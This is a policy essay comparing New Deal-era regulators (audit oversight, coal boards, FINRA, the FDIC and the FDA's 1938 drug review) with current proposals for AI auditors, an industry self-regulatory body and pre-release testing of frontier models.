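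In 2025 Republican lawmakers tried to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, according to Accounting Today's *SEC targets auditing 'bad actors' with new enforcement team*. In January 2026 the SEC replaced four of the PCAOB's five members and chose a retired Ernst & Young partner as chairman. It also cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million, with a 15 percent cut for the enforcement unit. The SEC has since begun building its own audit enforcement team. In August, Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the PCAOB planned to close the office that represents investors.

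Yet the PCAOB is still active. In November it cancelled the registrations of 97 audit firms. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) calls this the largest such action in the board's history. A new standard for how audit firms control the quality of their work takes effect on 15 December. The PCAOB has also set up five enforcement units, including one for AI. The number of cancelled registrations does not show how well the PCAOB inspects the large firms that audit most big companies. Those inspections are a better test of the board, because its chairman came from one of those firms.

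### What this suggests about external AI auditors

The auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire by the end of 2026 will start from a weaker position than accountants did in 1933. Carter could point to about 15,000 certified accountants and a service that most large companies already bought. Few organisations can test a frontier model, and they have not agreed on which tests a competent audit must include. Because there are very few frontier developers, a firm that audits them may depend on one or two from its first day, much as Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron.

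Carter's argument for private auditors is still somewhat persuasive. The government would struggle to hire enough AI testers, and outsiders who already know a company's systems can work faster. Private audits may therefore be the only way to examine many models soon. But the history of financial audits suggests that private AI audits should meet several conditions, though these are all inferences.

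The most important step is to stop developers from both choosing and paying their auditors. The PCAOB gets most of its budget from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, which Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) puts at $306 million this year. A company that dislikes an inspection cannot withhold the fee. A similar fee on AI developers could pay for auditors that CAISI assigns. Each auditor would need time to learn an unfamiliar system, so CAISI might keep the same one in place for a few years before replacing it.

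AI auditors should also run their own tests. An auditor who only reads a developer's safety report is relying on the company's own account, as Price Waterhouse did with Coster's inventory sheets. The auditor needs access to the model itself, including versions without the public version's safeguards, and needs to choose some tests without telling the developer in advance. For tests involving pathogens or cyberattacks, the auditor may need specialists, as Schenley did for its whiskey.

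An audit also needs consequences. Under the 1933 Act, a company without certified accounts could not complete the registration it needed to sell new shares to the public. The draft Great American AI Act would give AI auditors much less influence, because developers could ignore their recommendations. A stronger law could forbid the release of a model until the auditor had certified that the required tests were complete. It could also let people who are harmed sue an auditor for negligence, as the 1933 Act let investors do. That liability would have to be limited, though, because unlimited liability for a catastrophe could drive competent auditors out of the business.

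Finally, someone has to check the auditors from the start. CAISI could repeat a sample of each firm's tests every year and withdraw the licence of any firm whose results it could not reproduce. Congress would have to pay for that work. Even after this year's cuts, the PCAOB's budget is about 24 times the larger estimate of CAISI's budget.

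## Industry rule-writing under government supervision: coal boards, stockbrokers and the "FINRA for AI" plan

Private auditors check companies against rules that someone else wrote. In coal and stockbroking, Congress went further and let the industry help write the rules, even after the Supreme Court ended the NRA's codes in *Schechter*. The coal laws led to two decisions that still limit what an industry body may do. The stockbrokers' association survives as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which several AI executives and government officials now want to copy for AI.

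### The coal boards

Congress passed the Bituminous Coal Conservation Act in August 1935 to end price wars and wage cuts in soft coal. The act divided the coalfields into 23 districts, each with a board that set a minimum price for every mine. Hours and wages depended on private agreements. If companies that produced more than two-thirds of the nation's coal agreed on maximum hours with the representatives of more than half the miners, every company in the scheme had to accept those hours. Similar majorities in each district could set minimum wages.

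Joining the code was officially voluntary, but producers were under heavy financial pressure to join. Every producer owed a 15 percent tax on the price of its coal, and those that joined and obeyed the code got 90 percent of the tax back. Companies that stayed out also could not sell coal to the federal government, or to contractors for use in government work.

James Carter, president and a shareholder of the Carter Coal Company, sued the company to stop it from joining. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Act in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co* (1936). The majority held that mining was local production, which Congress could not regulate as interstate trade. They also held that Congress could not let some producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest. Justice George Sutherland called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Balkinization's *a modest revision of accepted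 wisdom* (2017) quotes his explanation that an official is at least "presumptively disinterested", while private producers may want to harm their competitors.

When Congress tried again in 1937, it dropped the rules on hours and wages, kept minimum prices, and gave the final decision on them to a public body, the National Bituminous Coal Commission. About twenty boards of producers could still propose prices for their districts. The commission could approve, reject or change each proposal, and could order a board to make one. It had to follow standards in the statute, such as the average cost of producing coal in each area. Companies outside the scheme paid a tax of 19.5 percent.

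Sunshine Anthracite, an Arkansas company, told the commission that its coal was not bituminous. After losing, it challenged the law itself. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the commission set the prices and the producers worked under its authority. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the scheme was "unquestionably valid" since "law-making is not entrusted to the industry".

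The two decisions established the basic rule on private delegation, the practice of giving a private body power to bind others. An industry body may draft rules and help administer them, but a public agency must decide whether they bind anyone. The law that survived had the heavier penalty for staying out, so pressure to join does not explain the different outcomes. The comparison is imperfect because the *Carter* majority never ruled on price-fixing and Roosevelt had appointed several new justices by 1940.

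Neither decision settled how closely the agency must look at what the industry proposes. Carter's lawyer had told the Court that under the NRA a single coal region had more than 27,000 sizes, varieties and prices of coal. An agency given a list that long may approve most of it on trust, much as Johnson's staff approved the early codes. The agency's legal authority to reject proposals satisfied the Court, but that authority protects the public only if the agency has enough staff to use it.

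### Stockbrokers and the shotgun behind the door

Douglas had supervised a similar arrangement as chairman of the SEC. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the stock exchanges wide discretion to govern their own members, while the SEC held powers in reserve. Douglas wanted the exchanges to lead. The Cato Institute (2026), in an essay on AI regulation, quotes him as saying that "Government would keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door." He wanted the SEC to be ready to use its powers but hoped it would never have to.

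The exchanges' rules did not cover dealers who traded shares directly with one another in the over-the-counter market. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended Douglas's approach to these dealers by letting them form an association that could write rules for its members and punish those who broke them, all under the SEC's supervision. They formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). An industry body with binding rules and a government supervisor is called a self-regulatory organisation (SRO).

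The SEC's role grew larger than Douglas had hoped. In the late 1960s brokers fell so far behind with their paperwork that many firms failed, and the New York Stock Exchange was still fixing its members' minimum commissions. In 1975 Congress subjected more of the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions to federal approval or review. It also gave the SEC more power to rewrite an SRO's rules, issue rules of its own and enforce the law directly. Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of the AI plan.

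Wider federal powers did not prevent the NASD's worst scandal. The association also owned the Nasdaq market, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 researchers noticed that dealers rarely used the odd eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. Investors paid for that gap on every trade. In 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had failed to police the market properly and that dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that the settlement had 14 conditions, including substantial public representation in the association's governance.

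FINRA, the NASD's successor, now oversees more than 3,200 firms. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's, and all of it comes from the industry. FINRA examines brokers, fines them and can bar them from the business. A broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months.

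Critics say FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who thinks some large brokers find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than proper compliance. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but a consulting firm found that it labelled none in the first year. The consultants thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. They advise securities litigation firms, so they have some interest in finding misconduct, but zero is still surprisingly low for an industry of that size.

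In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry representatives outnumber public ones on its board by one or two seats. It argues that the old conflict of interest disappeared when the NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that its staff and hearing panels make enforcement decisions independently. The audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA has a point about Nasdaq, but the brokers it regulates still fund it. The request matters for AI because people who want to copy FINRA often cite its public majority as a safeguard against capture.

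### How the idea reached the White House

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in April 2026. Thomas argued that safety work puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, because longer testing delays its models and loses it customers. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety commitment because its rivals had not made the same one. Compulsory rules would apply to every developer at once. Thomas suggested starting from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already included every major developer except xAI.

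Google adopted the FINRA structure in a white paper in June and called its version a "FARO". On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay that also drew the comparison with FINRA. He wanted the leading AI companies to fund a standards body with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. The body would define which models count as frontier models and test them for dangerous abilities, with help from government laboratories where national security was at stake. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them would become a condition of distributing a model in the United States.

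Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called the essay thoughtful, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it. Even David Sacks preferred the idea to direct federal regulation. Wide support from companies is weak evidence of how strict the body would be. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

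Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal. According to the report, which Claims Journal carried, the new regulator would answer to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Officials hoped to satisfy AI companies annoyed by the summer's improvised restrictions and Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks. Both industries would have more say in safety standards. The report did not specify how the regulator would test models, who would pay for it, or what the SEC would do.

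*FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026) likens today's AI industry to the largely unregulated finance of the 1930s. The comparison leaves out one advantage finance had, which is that the stock exchanges already governed their members when Congress put them under the SEC in 1934. AI companies have never run a common system of binding rules.

### Thomas's design, part by part

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) fills in many details that the other plans omit. Membership would extend to any organisation with a model trained using at least 10^26 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a threshold that only a handful of models on the market exceed. Thomas acknowledges that this measures the scale of training and not what a model can do. The government supervisor would therefore update the threshold, eventually replace it with a test of capability, and add individual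 companies that had arranged their work to avoid it. The SRO could only advise on where to draw the line, because its members would gain from drawing it in the wrong place. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them.

Thomas would have CAISI's testers act as the supervisor. They would move out of NIST, which is not a regulator, but stay in the Commerce Department. The SEC knows how to oversee an SRO but has neither the technical staff nor the security clearances to judge a model's biological or hacking abilities. A new commission would take years to set up, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* it would be no more independent of the president than a department is.

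Thomas therefore looks to the SRO's own board for independence. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. A candidate would need majority support from both groups, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Thomas wants independent members whom the industry respects, but requiring support from both groups would also let industry members block anyone they expected to be strict. The independent majority could therefore still be friendly to developers.

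The SRO would draft the rules, which would take effect only after the supervisor approved them. Because an SRO might write one weak set of rules and then stop, the supervisor could demand a rule on a subject by a deadline and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. This resembles the 1937 coal law, under which the commission could order a board to propose prices and then change them. Thomas would limit the supervisor's edits to listed subjects, and would require public comment, stated reasons and court review. In April Thomas had suggested letting minor changes, such as new test benchmarks, take effect at once, as FINRA's do. If every update must wait for approval, the SRO loses some of the speed that was a main reason for creating it.

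Enforcement would consist mostly of inspections, in which the SRO's staff would audit how companies choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before anyone could use them, even inside the company that built them. The SRO would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the supervisor would suspend models or impose large fines. Thomas expects developers to support enforcement because each wants its rivals to face scrutiny. That is plausible when one company breaks a rule that the others obey, but less so when all of them would benefit from a weak rule, as Nasdaq's dealers benefited from wide price gaps.

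Thomas proposes funding this with a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Congress would set the levy's upper and lower limits. This arrangement would prevent any single developer from threatening to withhold its money, although some big sellers of computing power, such as Google, also build frontier models. The levy would have to cover high salaries, since Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. Developers would also lend staff to the committees that draft the rules.

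Pay is central to Thomas's case for an SRO over an ordinary agency. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency the same salaries, fees and freedom from slow procedures, but says it never has. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors, falls between an SRO and an agency because it is funded by an industry fee but the SEC appoints its members.

### Cato's prediction that federal control will grow

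The Cato Institute expects an AI version of FINRA to repeat the history of the original. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) that can keep a model off the market holds power over billions of dollars of investment, so companies and courts will demand government review of its decisions. Each new layer of approval and appeal makes the SRO slower and more like the federal agency it was supposed to replace. But with less supervision, a private body would exercise public power without answering to the public.

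Cato is probably right that federal control over an SRO tends to grow. But Cato also grants that some of the growth in federal control over brokers was justified, and the Nasdaq scandal suggests that the SEC needed its powers. FINRA still writes most of its rules and does most of the inspecting. That is a tolerable result if the main goal is to have skilled inspectors funded by the industry, but a failure if the goal is to keep the government out.

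Douglas's shotgun image also assumed that the government already had the power to step in. By the time of the Maloney Act, the SEC was an established agency with a record of winning in court. CAISI has a small budget and no power to give orders. If an AI SRO were set up this year, its supervisor could not credibly threaten to do the job itself, and Thomas's system of deadlines depends on that threat. This suggests that Congress should strengthen CAISI before it creates an SRO, or at least at the same time.

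Cato itself proposes a group of smaller private bodies, each attached to an agency with expertise in its subject. One for cyberattacks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set the minimum standards and decide which models they cover. The private bodies would test and audit, but only a government agency could force a company to hand over information, fine it or keep its model off the market.

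That division of powers would probably hold up better in court. The division by subject is more doubtful. A general-purpose model can help with both hacking and biology, so its developer would answer to several bodies at once. No existing department regulates the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. Cato also acknowledges that companies might look for the most lenient body.

### The constitutional objection

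*Sunshine Anthracite* supports an AI SRO that only drafts rules, and in 2025, in *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court again accepted a private body that advised while an agency decided. Lawsuits over horse racing have clarified how much control the agency needs. In 2020 Congress let a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write national rules on doping and track safety. A federal appeals court ruled against this arrangement in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules, and within weeks Congress gave the FTC that power. The coal commission was given the same power in 1937, and the government supervisor in Thomas's plan would have it too.

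Punishment is harder to delegate. FINRA tried to expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities through a fast procedure, and Alpine sued. In an early ruling in 2024, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion would put a broker out of business, so a later review might come too late. FINRA changed its procedure, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. In the horse-racing cases, appeals courts disagreed about whether the private authority could enforce its rules at all.

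Thomas leaves suspensions of released models to the supervisor, which fits the *Alpine* ruling. But a model that failed the SRO's tests could not be released at all. Its developer could argue that this amounts to expulsion, because a private body has kept it out of business before any official has looked at the case. Cato suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for government review and decide in advance whether a company may release a model with extra safeguards while it appeals. For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, making the company wait would be safer, but the review would then have to finish within days or weeks.

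A more sweeping argument comes from Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, which has filed a brief against FINRA in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026), Morgan says that the people who run FINRA exercise government power without being appointed as the Constitution requires. The Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint senior officials with the Senate's consent, although Congress can let the president or a department head appoint lesser ones. If courts agreed with Morgan, the damage would extend far beyond AI, since brokers have worked under this system since the 1930s. The April ruling in *Alpine* suggests that lower courts are reluctant to go that far.

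Still, the objection is awkward for Thomas, who values the board because the president cannot remove its members. Having the supervisor appoint the board, as the SEC does with the PCAOB, would largely answer Morgan's objection. But the supervisor could then also replace the members, as the SEC did at the PCAOB this year, and the board would lose the protection Thomas wants. After *Slaughter*, a body with real power over companies may not be able to be both legally secure and independent of the president.

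Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, agrees that the government has too little expertise and moves too slowly, and he calls this a serious argument for using private experts (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). But he thinks supporters have not fully faced the legal barriers or the repeated failures of earlier schemes.

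### Capture, secrets and unreliable tests

FINRA has thousands of members, most of them too small to influence it alone. An AI SRO might have a dozen, including several of the richest companies in the world. Thomas argues, however, that a supervisor can watch a dozen companies much more closely than thousands, and that a fraud like Bernard Madoff's would be harder to hide. Thomas also doubts that large developers could use safety rules to shut out newcomers, because anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can afford the paperwork.

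The first reply is only partly convincing. Having few members makes violations easier to see, but it also helps the members agree on weak rules. The cotton mills' association, for example, never appointed the experts it knew it needed. An AI SRO would also need an exemption from the antitrust laws, as the NRA's industries did. Congress could limit that exemption to safety work, so that developers could not use a "minimum testing period" to agree on when to release their next models.

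The Washington Examiner's article proposes a compulsory self-regulatory organization (SRO) that would lapse after five years unless Congress voted to renew it. This would force lawmakers to look at the results, but it would also give a well-funded industry a regular chance to weaken the law. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework*, accepts an SRO only as one part of AI regulation.

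The most practical doubts come from *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. The three compare industry funding to the way banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. They also worry that public members of a board can slowly drift towards the industry's view, even when they hold most of the seats.

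Nguyen and colleagues' next concern, which has no parallel at FINRA, is that a body testing every company's unreleased models would learn secrets useful to foreign armies and hackers, which would make it a target for spies. If the government classified too much of the body's work, the public could not judge it. If the body avoided sensitive subjects, the United States might first learn about a dangerous ability from an enemy. They propose deciding in advance which results are public, which only the developer sees, and which stay classified.

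Tests of AI models are also less reliable than audits of brokers' accounts, because models change after the test and companies now decide what outsiders may examine. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's continuing process for finding and fixing problems, and describe early results as provisional. They would tie the industry's funding to the access it gives, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, AI companies would pay only for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions would run the tests.

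Thomas's levy addresses part of the complaint about funding, and a statute could guarantee access. But Thomas wants the companies' expertise used in writing the rules, while Nguyen and colleagues want the companies' money and influence kept out of that process. One possible compromise would let company engineers advise on how to run a test, while people with no stake in the result decide what counts as passing.

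### Regulatory markets

An older proposal would make private regulators compete. Hadfield and Clark first published the idea in 2019 and develop it in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Jack Clark works at Anthropic. The government would set target results, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private companies to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to invent better methods, and the government would check their results and could withdraw their licences.

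Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make the value judgements, such as how much risk to accept, and leave only the technical methods to private firms. An SRO mixes the two, because the industry helps to decide how strict the rules should be. But developers who can choose their regulator have a reason to pick a lenient one. Thomas adds that the government would need its own tests to check the private regulators' work, so it would duplicate much of that work.

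The plan suits harms that happen often enough to measure. A government can compare accident rates among self-driving cars, but it cannot wait for several AI catastrophes to learn which regulator prevents them best. Hadfield and Clark themselves say that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances.

### Where the plan stands

Hassabis wanted the new body to be running by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely. On 3 September, the Washington Examiner reported that the administration was still considering the idea. The voluntary accord later that month did not set up a common body to write binding rules. Clayton's task force could revive the plan in its report, due by February, and Clayton knows FINRA from his time at the SEC.

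Thomas thinks the president could start without Congress. Under the Defense Production Act, the government could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect them from antitrust lawsuits. CAISI would approve the group's testing guidelines, and federal agencies would buy AI only from companies that followed them. But only a statute could make membership compulsory.

Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reports on proposals for an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting. The exchange is an existing SRO and can already propose rules under the 1934 Act, so it needs the SEC's approval but no new law. The exchange's reach is limited because companies can choose where to list, and in July neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public.

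## Examination before entry: insured banks in 1933 and new drugs in 1938

Several of the AI plans would keep a model off the market until someone has tested it. Two New Deal agencies had similar jobs. From 1933 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had to examine thousands of banks before it could insure their deposits, and from 1938 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the safety of new drugs before companies could sell them. The FDIC had a fixed deadline and at first almost no staff. The FDA had staff, but a drug could legally go on sale if the agency did not act within 60 days.

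### Three months to examine 7,834 banks

The Roosevelt administration wanted to wait a year before starting deposit insurance. Senator Arthur Vandenberg objected that "the need is greater in the next year than for the next hundred years". Congress adopted his plan for a temporary fund, which would open on 1 January 1934 and insure each depositor for up to $2,500. A permanent scheme would follow in July. According to the FDIC, its directors did not organise as a board until 11 September 1933. They set up a Division of Examinations on 1 October, three months before the fund was due to open.

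About 5,900 banks were national banks or state banks in the Federal Reserve System. Federal regulators already examined them, so they needed only a certificate from the Treasury secretary to be insured. State banks outside the System had to apply to the FDIC, and 7,834 did.

According to the FDIC's *Bank Examination and Supervision*, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, and state banking departments lent or transferred examiners to the FDIC. The FDIC also recruited bankers and former examiners. It opened offices in 47 cities, mostly inside those of state supervisors or the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal agency that lent to banks and invested in them. At its peak in December, the temporary force had nearly 1,700 examiners and 900 support staff, or fewer than five banks per examiner. The FDIC could grow this fast because people already knew how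 to examine banks. Federal officials had supervised national banks since 1863, and by 1914 every state examined its banks regularly.

The standard was also simple. The state supervisor had to certify that a bank was solvent, and the FDIC then checked whether the bank's assets were worth at least as much as its debts. One in ten of the state banks that the FDIC admitted had no capital to absorb further losses. A stricter test would probably have scared depositors away from the weakest banks and caused more of those banks to fail.

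By the end of 1933 the FDIC had approved 83 percent of the applicants and refused 12 percent. It had yet to decide on 4 percent and had not examined a few others. Nearly all of the 977 banks it refused were insolvent. A special department helped them raise money. Local people bought bad assets or contributed funds, directors gave personal guarantees, and the Reconstruction Finance Corporation invested. In the end only 140 of the 977 could not qualify.

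### Two thousand certificates and a promise

The larger problem was among the banks that federal regulators already supervised. Late in 1933 officials realised that as many as 2,000 of them, about a third, did not deserve a certificate. Roosevelt had told the public that the banks would be in sound condition when insurance began. Jesse Jones, the head of the RFC, feared the truth would destroy public confidence, so he made a deal with Henry Morgenthau at the Treasury. Morgenthau certified the banks, and Jones promised the RFC would make them sound within six months.

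The FDIC opened on time, with 13,201 banks, partly because the government vouched for banks it knew to be weak. The RFC backed that promise with $1.35 billion in bank capital in late 1933 and early 1934. Secrecy was also easier to justify in banking than in most fields, because the news that a bank is weak can itself cause the run that closes it.

In early 1934 the FDIC applied a stricter test to the banks it had already admitted, deciding that a safe bank needed sound capital equal to at least 10 percent of its deposits. By the end of June it had re-examined every bank that fell short. The share of admitted state banks below that level fell from 35 percent at first to 13 percent at the end of the year. By then the FDIC had sent most of the borrowed examiners home and kept about 450. In 1935 Congress tightened the requirements for new applicants, who also had to satisfy the FDIC about their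 earnings prospects, management and usefulness to the community.

Only nine insured banks failed in 1934. This is weak evidence that the first examinations were good, because about 4,000 of the weakest banks had never reopened after the bank holiday of March 1933. The FDIC's own annual report attributed the low number of failures to the closing of those weak banks, money from the RFC and a better economy.

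The temporary fund, which Congress extended twice, also gave FDIC staff time to draft a replacement for the planned permanent scheme. That scheme would have exposed banks to almost unlimited charges. Congress passed the staff's draft in 1935 with few changes.

### How banks came to pay for the FDIC

Banks did not pay for their own admission to deposit insurance. The Treasury and the twelve Federal Reserve Banks put up $289 million in starting capital. The FDIC's accounts for 1933 and 1934 show $7.0 million of investment income against $9.8 million of administrative expenses. Banks paid a charge into the temporary fund, but the FDIC later credited it towards what they owed under the permanent one.

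From 1935 each insured bank paid one-twelfth of one percent of its total deposits a year, or about $833 for every million dollars. The FDIC calculated that banks would have had to pay about one-third of one percent, four times that rate, to cover depositors' losses between 1865 and 1934. The lower rate would have covered the losses only excluding the crisis years. The FDIC argued that recent reforms had made failures less likely, and Congress also let it borrow up to $975 million from the Treasury.

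The levy soon raised far more than the FDIC spent. In 1936 it brought in $35.6 million, while administration cost $8.3 million and bank failures cost $2.6 million. By the end of 1948 the FDIC had repaid all its starting capital. Unlike CAISI, it did not have to ask Congress for an appropriation each year.

An insurer also has a reason to examine carefully, because it pays if a bank it admitted later fails. Similarly, according to the FDIC's history, members of the small mutual insurance funds of the nineteenth century rarely overlooked another banker's misdeeds because they would share the cost. Neither the FDA nor CAISI has money at stake in this way.

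### The elixir

The FDA gained its new power because of a disaster. Under a 1906 law, the agency could act against a drug only after it was on sale, and only if it was adulterated or falsely labeled. A bill to replace that law had been before Congress since 1933, delayed by disputes over advertising, the seizure of goods and limits on poisonous apple sprays.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a valuable new treatment for infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance in its laboratory, then sent out 633 shipments. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) counts 105 deaths among patients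 who took it. Many of the victims were children with sore throats.

The FDA put almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to work finding the bottles. They went through thousands of sales slips and tracked down 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after Texas authorities had jailed him. They and other officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. They had legal grounds to do so because "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA would have had no authority to recover it.

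Selling an untested drug was legal. A look at the medical journals or a few simple tests on animals would have shown that this one was deadly. Scientists already knew how to do such tests, so Congress could require them.

### Sixty days, and then approval

Under the Act that Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938, a company that wanted to sell a new drug had to apply to the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA. The company had to submit its safety studies, the drug's ingredients, its manufacturing methods and the proposed label, along with any samples the secretary requested. The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the secretary postponed that date, to as late as 180 days after filing, or refused the application after offering a hearing. The grounds for refusal included inadequate tests, signs of danger, and too little information to judge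 the drug's safety.

So the company had to supply the proof, but the drug could go on sale unless the agency acted. Senator Royal Copeland's bill, which the Senate passed in May 1938, would instead have barred a new drug until the secretary had issued a finding that it was "not unsafe for use".

The FDIC had to build a staff from nothing, but the FDA had been enforcing the 1906 law for three decades, and its new-drug reviewers could call on its other technical divisions and on outside experts. *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs*, by Smith, the physician who headed the reviewers in 1956, counts 10,350 applications since the Act passed, or about eleven a week. Of these, 7,365 took effect. About 1,800 of the rest were incomplete, some 600 were for products that turned out not to be new drugs, and companies withdrew another 500, usually after the FDA objected that they had not shown the drug was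 safe. The remaining 100 were still pending.

These figures suggest that reviewers usually held drugs back by asking for better evidence rather than by formally refusing them. They do not show how many applications took effect only because nobody had time to read them properly. Smith, who was defending his own branch, thought most new drugs would have been safe without government control, but he believed that preventing even rare injuries justified that control.

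The usual example of the system's success is thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in Germany and England. A reviewer objected in time to prevent automatic clearance under the 60-day default, and the FDA refused to clear the drug for sale. Ballentine credits the 1938 law with sparing the United States a similar tragedy.

Congress changed the default anyway, in the *Drug Amendments of 1962*. A company now needs explicit approval before it can sell a new drug. The government has 180 days, or longer if the company agrees, to approve the application or offer a hearing. If officials miss the deadline, the drug stays off the market. The company must also show that the drug works, with evidence from well-controlled studies.

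The 1938 and 1962 drug laws were both lenient toward drugs already for sale. The 1938 Act exempted older drugs that kept essentially the same labels, even if experts did not generally consider them safe. In 1962, Congress treated every drug application then in effect as approved, according to FDA's *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*.

### Where the "FDA for AI" argument holds and fails

People have been proposing an "FDA for AI" since at least 2017. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to examine the idea. The resulting 2024 report, *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, is based on expert opinion and contains no new data on how well drug approval works.

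The institute finds the comparison between drugs and AI strongest on the burden of proof. A drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it, and to keep records of how it reached that conclusion. Without a similar approval process for AI, people learn about a harmful system from journalists, whistleblowers or victims, often too late to repair the damage. The FDA's power to keep a product off the market also gives it leverage that fines do not, since the largest technology companies can treat a fine as an ordinary expense.

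The comparison with AI is weaker on what counts as entry. The FDA's authority begins when a company wants to market a drug. An AI developer may use a model only inside the company, sell access to it, or let other firms adapt it. The institute points out that if building any AI system for internal use counted, Walmart would be an AI company. It also criticises thresholds based on computing power, because a system's danger depends heavily on where and how people use it.

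Drug law offers a partial answer to the problem of internal use, although the institute does not make this comparison. The 1938 Act exempted drugs that went only to qualified experts for research. In 1962 Congress let the government attach conditions to that exemption, such as animal tests before the first human trial and records of patient outcomes. An AI law could similarly require a short safety filing before a developer uses a powerful model internally and a full examination before it sells access.

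An AI regulator would also need a rule for which model updates to examine. Under the 1938 Act, a new dose, a new use or a new mixture of old ingredients could make a familiar drug count as new. By 1956 Smith's branch was handling more than 4,500 supplements and related letters a year, several times the number of new applications. AI developers change their models often, so examining every change would soon take up most of a regulator's time.

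### If the tester runs out of time

| Rule | If the examiner has not decided | What the examiner looks for | Who pays for the examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance, 1933 (state banks outside the Federal Reserve) | The bank may stay open but has no insurance | Assets at least equal to debts | Treasury and Federal Reserve capital at first, then a levy on banks |
| New drugs, 1938 | The drug may go on sale after 60 days, or up to 180 if the agency postpones | Safety | Company for the studies, taxpayers for the review |
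| New drugs since 1962 | The drug stays off the market | Safety and effectiveness | The same, with fees from companies since 1992 |
| June 2026 order on AI | The developer may release the model anyway | Ability to carry out cyber operations | Agencies' existing budgets |

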